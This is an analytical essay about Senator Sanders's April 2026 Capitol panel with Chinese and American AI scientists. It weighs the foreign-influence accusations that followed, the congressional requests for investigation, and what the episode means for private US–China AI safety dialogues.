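On April 29, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont hosted a public discussion at the US Capitol about the existential threat from AI. Two of the four experts attended in person, and the other two, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, joined by video from China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Xue and Zeng had both signed IDAIS statements. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent condemned the invitation before the event began, and in June the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee cited the panel when asking for an investigation of Chinese influence. American critics complained that the panel would help China, whereas Chinese critics of Western AI safety advocates complain that those advocates want to hold China back.

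### What the speakers proposed

Xue, a dean at Tsinghua University, chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. Zeng belongs to the same committee and heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Sanders mentioned these roles when introducing the two. The guests in the Capitol were Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. Most of the audience were congressional staff and progressive activists, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*.

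Sanders first asked whether Geoffrey Hinton was exaggerating when he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. Tegmark thought the risk of ending civilization was probably much higher than 20 percent if AI remained unregulated, and Krueger put the risk above 50 percent if nobody acted. Zeng said nobody had shown how to make superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safe enough to avoid catastrophe. Broadband Breakfast reported that all four panelists agreed such warnings were not overstated. But the full transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* shows that Sanders never asked Xue the question. Xue spoke instead of the "great uncertainty" surrounding AI risks.

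The speakers' proposals differed a good deal:

- **Xue** wanted "safe zones" in which American and Chinese scientists could develop safety standards and technical protocols despite their countries' rivalry. He also wanted the two countries to help poorer ones gain access to AI.
- **Zeng** wanted to keep AI away from decisions about nuclear weapons. He said that he, Xue and Tegmark had all supported a statement on stopping superintelligence, but he was not against powerful AI as such.
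- **Tegmark** wanted AI companies to meet safety standards before selling their products, as sandwich shops must.
- **Krueger** wanted the US government to tell China and other countries that the technology was out of hand and that they all needed to stop.

In March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had announced a bill to halt construction of new AI data centers in the United States. At the panel, he welcomed local opposition to data centers as a sign that people wanted a say. Neither Chinese guest mentioned data centers, the bill or American export controls on chips.

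A critic could also fairly say that the event revealed little about how far Beijing restrains itself. Xue described China's AI regulation in mostly favorable terms, conceding unspecified "weaknesses and problems", and nobody asked about the Chinese government's use of AI for surveillance or censorship.

### Two different objections

Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI" and said the real danger was another country setting the global standard. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also criticized the inclusion of Chinese scientists. Rick Crawford, chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, called Sanders a threat to national security in a Fox Business interview, according to Particle News' *House Intel Chair Calls Sanders a National Security Threat Over AI Panel*. Bessent and Crawford both spoke before the panel took place,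 so they were reacting to the guest list.

Several news outlets were hostile too. Fox News accused Sanders of "cozying up" to Chinese officials, and a Washington Post editorial called his idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. According to Pekingnology, the editorial also said the two academics made the case for involving the United Nations. Xue did mention UN bodies, but mainly to say that existing international efforts were fragmented and not very effective.

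The most substantial argument in the press came from Butler's *Bernie the Dupe*, in a Wall Street Journal opinion newsletter. Butler pointed to Beijing's repression of minorities and its ambition to displace the United States, and recalled that the Soviet Union often broke arms agreements unless American power deterred it. He compared Sanders with Henry Wallace, the former vice president who hoped in the 1940s that friendly competition would bring the American and Soviet systems closer. Butler's argument is a strong objection to a pause that nobody can verify, such as the one Krueger seemed to want. It is weaker against Xue's proposal, since American scientists could help write a safety standard without trusting the Chinese government to obey it.

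Other American critics objected to the panel's message, not to its Chinese guests. In the podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna described the panel as a stage in Sanders's "descent into doomerism". The transcript gives some support to their complaint that Sanders favored a conclusion. He had invited no one who doubted the danger. Zeng spent much of his first answer on people who wrongly think current AI understands them, but Sanders summarized it as a concern that AI could escape human control, and Zeng agreed.

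### The Bitcoin Policy Institute's case

On May 18, the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, published the most detailed attack on the panel, *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). The institute favors building more computing infrastructure in the United States, which it considers essential to national security. Sam Lyman, who wrote the paper, used to direct public policy at Riot Platforms, a digital assets and AI infrastructure company, and later became Bessent's chief speechwriter. He has therefore worked for an industry that a moratorium on data centers would hurt and for the official who led the criticism of the panel. The institute discloses this background, which doesn't make the paper's claims false, but they deserve as much scrutiny as claims from an AI-risk organization.

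Lyman describes three channels of foreign influence. Chinese and Russian state media criticize American data centers. Neville Roy Singham, an American living in Shanghai, funds left-wing nonprofits that oppose export controls and American AI companies. Foundations set up by Swiss and British billionaires fund groups that campaign against data centers. Lyman calls the panel "the culmination of an influence campaign" across all three channels and presents Xue and Zeng as veteran voices of Chinese state media.

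Parts of this are well documented. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN blamed data centers for rising American energy prices while the Chinese government was subsidizing up to half the energy costs of data centers in China. Xue is a counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet, and CGTN has interviewed him. Zeng used one of Xi Jinping's foreign-policy slogans in a 2022 article for China Daily. An American listener has good reason to remember these connections, since neither man could easily contradict his government in front of the US Senate.

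But some of the paper's claims about Xue and the panel are wrong or misleading, as the transcript and Lyman's own dates and descriptions show.

| Lyman's claim | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Xue gave CGTN an interview about chip restrictions less than three months before the panel | The interview aired on February 20, 2025, 14 months before the panel |
| Xue called the restrictions "counterproductive" | The word comes from CGTN's summary of the interview, as Lyman notes elsewhere |
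| Xue repeated this position at the Capitol | Xue didn't mention export controls there |
| The Chinese guests came to advise the United States on slowing its AI buildout | Neither mentioned data centers, though Zeng's call to stop superintelligence would slow developers in every country |

Xue's and Zeng's appearances in state media are also weak evidence that they serve as propagandists. The Chinese state controls the country's main English-language outlets, so a well-known Chinese expert on AI policy will probably appear in them whether or not the government directs what they say. The articles and interviews that Lyman lists for the two are about AI ethics, global governance and chips. None is about American data centers, although Lyman writes that Xue and Zeng had spent years following the state media's playbook on the issues the moratorium addresses.

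Lyman traces none of the foreign money to the panel or its speakers. The headline figure of more than $2 billion covers foreign donations to American advocacy groups of many kinds. Lyman also cites a count in which 12 groups that actively oppose data centers received more than $39 million from foreign donors, most of them Swiss, British or Danish.

The paper relies heavily on timing as evidence of coordination. Sanders introduced the bill 107 days after more than 230 organizations signed a public letter demanding a moratorium, which Lyman considers suspiciously efficient. But a senator who agreed with the letter could easily draft a bill in that time without help from abroad. Lyman's conclusion leaves it to investigators to determine whether the three channels formally coordinate, although the introduction calls the panel their culmination.

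### What Congress asked for

Republicans in Congress quickly cited the paper. On June 4, Representative Brett Guthrie, chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and two colleagues referred to it when they asked the administration for a briefing on Chinese influence over opposition to data centers. Portuondo (2026), in *Republicans probe China’s influence in data center opposition*, noted that the reports behind the letter did not establish direct coordination between foreign governments and particular American campaigns. When asked that day whether he was worried that China was funding the movement, President Trump replied, "No, I'm not worried about it," and added that "they do things to us, and we do things to them".

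Six days later Senator Tom Cotton wrote to the Justice Department asking it to investigate. He complained that two of the four panelists were "Chinese government affiliates" and that one came from Tsinghua, which hosts defense laboratories. His letter (Cotton, 2026) contains no intelligence findings and cites only Lyman's paper and a 2023 New York Times investigation of Singham. The Washington Times (2026) identified him as chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee and reported the letter as the disclosure of a covert Chinese campaign.

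The accusation against Singham became more definite as people repeated it. Police in Delhi had alleged that the Chinese government was the "ultimate paymaster" of Singham's network. They did so in a charge sheet, which is an accusation and not a court's finding. Lyman first reported this as a police allegation, then wrote in the conclusion that payments in India had been "judicially identified" as Chinese government money. Cotton wrote that "various investigations have found" the Chinese government to be the paymaster.

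In July, six House members sent the Justice Department another request based on the paper. Their letter (Representative Gooden's office, 2026) focuses on Singham and on whether groups working on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as foreign agents. It doesn't mention the Sanders panel. One of the articles it cites, from Fox News, reported that the department had opened a grand jury investigation into Singham's funding of left-wing groups.

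There is better evidence that people linked to China have secretly tried to influence the American debate about data centers. In June, OpenAI reported such operations, though its chief investigator, Ben Nimmo, saw no signs that they had succeeded, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). In August, the social media company X identified about 200 suspected Chinese accounts posting about American AI and energy policy (Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026)). But fake accounts are very different from two professors who speak under their own names. Opposition to data centers also has obvious domestic causes, such as electricity bills and water use. In a Gallup poll that Michigan Public cites, 71 percent of Americans opposed data centers in their communities. Halper's Washington Post article, *Amid Data Center Protests, a Billionaire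 and the Trump Administration*, reported that claims of a foreign plot rested on "scant evidence".

### No known inquiry into IDAIS

There appears to be no public record of an attack or official inquiry that names IDAIS, SAIF or FAR.AI as its target. Lyman's paper and the letters from Cotton and the six House members don't mention these organizations or their funders Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the Packard Foundation. Lyman also doesn't mention that Xue and Zeng had signed IDAIS statements, which would have helped someone trying to show that the two regularly press Westerners to restrain AI.

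The absence of American criticism doesn't show that critics consider SAIF impartial. They may not have heard of IDAIS, or may not consider scientists' statements worth attacking. Lyman's method could easily be extended to SAIF. Tallinn is a foreign donor who funds American organizations that want stricter rules for AI, so he fits Lyman's third channel better than anyone on the Sanders panel. IDAIS participants have also met senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai. A senator who objects to a State Council counsellor appearing by video would probably object more to a meeting with a member of the Politburo.

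Critics could make such an accusation without proving that China controlled SAIF. Senate staff once accused the Western scientists at Pugwash of being naive rather than disloyal, and Butler likewise thinks Sanders is a dupe rather than an agent. A convener would find this kind of charge hard to disprove, because the accusers already accept that the convener is sincere.

### Replies to the critics

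Sanders answered the criticism on the day of the panel. He told reporters that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could do the same, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). He added that competition between the countries didn't rule out cooperation to make AI safe. On May 11, days before a summit in Beijing, Sanders welcomed the news that the governments would discuss AI (*Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*). He urged Trump and Xi to let scientists share technical information and develop red lines, to ensure AI models were safe, and to work towards a treaty banning superintelligence.

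The comparison with Trump answers the objection that Americans should not talk to Chinese people about AI at all, but it doesn't fully answer Bessent's. Someone could favor the summit and still dislike the panel, because an official negotiator works under instructions from an elected government, while a senator who opposes that government's AI policy can choose guests who support his own view.

Brian Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, made a more practical case for cooperation in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (2026). He thought the panel was generally sound, though he allowed that one could accuse Sanders of intervening too often. He proposed a joint Track 1.5 committee to maintain a list of warning signs in AI models, such as seeking power or acting against people. He also wanted the two governments to track dangerous AI agents built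 by malicious groups, and their universities to study existential risk together more openly. The committee would have to persuade companies to share what they know about their unpublished models, which would be hard because the companies compete with each other. Still, none of the three proposals requires either country to stop developing AI.

Krueger defended dialogue even with a country considered an enemy. In *On today's panel with Bernie Sanders*, he wrote that he had wanted to offer "keep talking" as a lesson from history at the event. He recalled arguing for years with Yoshua Bengio, now a founder of IDAIS, before Bengio came to worry about extinction. When Krueger asked what would have worked sooner, Bengio said he should have talked to him more. The story is a good argument for patience, but a skeptical guest at a dialogue might also notice that the purpose of talking in it is to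 persuade the other person.

Former American officials have offered an argument that should appeal more to hawks. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said in July that official talks are "how we get visibility into where China is going". She argued that by staying away, Americans would lose the chance to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

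Chu's argument is a good reply to the claim that only China gains from dialogue, but it would serve a convener poorly because Chinese officials can read it too. A scientist in Beijing will not find it easier to get permission to attend if Americans describe such talks as a way to find weaknesses. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) reports a similar case. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the American group Alliance for Secure AI and tries to interest conservatives in AI safety, said the United States should negotiate from strength because the Chinese Communist Party was "our adversary". This may well help him in Washington, but it would make his group an unlikely host for Chinese scientists.

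### The administration's own talks with Beijing

On May 14, fifteen days after the panel, Bessent announced that American and Chinese delegations in Beijing were discussing AI guardrails and would set up a protocol of best practices (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Trump said after the summit that he and Xi had discussed possibly working together on guardrails. Two months later, Chow reported that few details had emerged.

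Bessent's two positions are more compatible than they look, because he evidently accepted discussing AI safety with China as long as the US government was in charge and the talks didn't slow American companies. He wanted the United States to keep its lead, which he thought was the reason Beijing was willing to talk, and he wanted as much innovation as safety allowed. The talks he described dealt with misuse by non-state actors, whereas the panel was mostly about loss of control and included calls to stop developing superintelligence. In June he still called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), from Senator Banks's office.

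Official talks therefore give private conveners only limited protection. They make it harder to argue that talking with Chinese experts about AI is disloyal in itself. But an official who sees those talks as a way to protect an American lead may still see a call by scientists for mandatory limits as a threat to that lead.

Trump's remarks became harsher over the summer. In May he had discussed guardrails with Xi, and in June he was not worried about Chinese money behind the opposition to data centers. On August 31, he wrote that China "could not be happier" with the movement against data centers (Washington Examiner's *Trump says communities that don’t build data centers will be ‘backwards’* (2026)). In mid-September he called AI risks a hoax and efforts to limit the technology a "SICK conspiracy", and said that he was a sufficient guardrail himself, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI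 risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Dominican Republic Post's *Trump says calls for more control on AI are a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026) reported that the supposed aim of the conspiracy was to let China out-develop the United States.

CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026) noted that the September remarks followed Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. Chinese state media had just condemned the same call as a plan to keep China down.

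### Helping China and holding China back

The same proposal can attract both accusations. Suppose American developers are seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and the two governments agree to stop training more powerful models for a year. If both keep their word, China is still seven months behind when the year ends, and a Chinese critic can say the agreement froze an American lead. If only the United States keeps its word and Chinese developers continue at their old pace, they finish the year five months ahead, and an American critic can say the agreement handed the lead to China.

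The American accusation therefore depends largely on cheating, while the Chinese one applies even if everyone is honest. Reliable verification, which the participants in Venice proposed researching, would answer much of the American accusation but none of the Chinese one. A Chinese official might want access to chips or to the benefits of foreign AI in return, and such concessions would make American critics more suspicious.

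American critics of the panel suspected the Chinese guests of serving Beijing and the American host of being naive, while Chinese critics of Amodei suspected him of using safety to serve American interests. A convener in SAIF's position could face both suspicions at once, and evidence that satisfied one group might alarm the other. Having a Chinese co-host, for instance, makes a dialogue look less Western in Beijing but adds to the suspicion of Chinese influence in Washington.

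Sanders's bill gave the American accusation more force than the panel alone would have. A moratorium on American data centers would restrain only the United States, whatever China did. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called it "idiocy" and warned that it would give China the edge. The critics then attributed the bill's purpose to Sanders's guests, who hadn't mentioned the bill. IDAIS asks for the same restraints in both countries in its statements, so this argument would not apply directly to them, though a critic who expected China to cheat could still make it.

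### How far the panel resembles a private dialogue

Scientists at an IDAIS meeting spend several days together, question each other in private and argue over the wording of a joint statement. At the Capitol, four speakers shared 75 minutes and answered a politician's questions on a livestream. Xue and Zeng knew that officials in both Washington and Beijing could watch, which left them little room to admit a weakness or change their minds. The event produced no joint statement, so they did not have to decide exactly what they would sign.

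Much of the hostility was about Sanders. Butler brought up his record of sympathy for communist countries, and the Washington Examiner opinion article *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) called him a "useful idiot" through whom Beijing "appears to be orchestrating" opposition to data centers. The article offered no evidence of contact between Sanders and Beijing beyond the panel. Critics could not have used Sanders's socialism against Stuart Russell or the Brookings Institution.

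Xue's history suggests that the setting mattered a great deal. He had been signing IDAIS statements since March 2024, had met the Brookings–Tsinghua delegations in Munich and had held a fellowship at Brookings. None of this seems to have caused a comparable uproar. Within three weeks of his saying similar things next to a senator who wanted to block data centers, critics described him as part of a foreign campaign. Either American critics tolerate unofficial dialogue when politicians are not involved, or they had not noticed his earlier participation.

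If private dialogues have been protected by critics' inattention, they could lose that protection as soon as someone publishes a guest list. A public panel leaves a transcript that anyone can use to check a claim such as Lyman's about export controls. If someone gave a false account of a private meeting, the convener would have to either leave it uncorrected or break its promise of confidentiality.

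For his next event, Sanders arranged a private briefing on September 16 for senators of both parties with Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated an AI security incident (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). None of the three named speakers was Chinese. Sanders may have wanted to avoid another fight, or may have thought that a briefing about recent American incidents didn't need Chinese experts.
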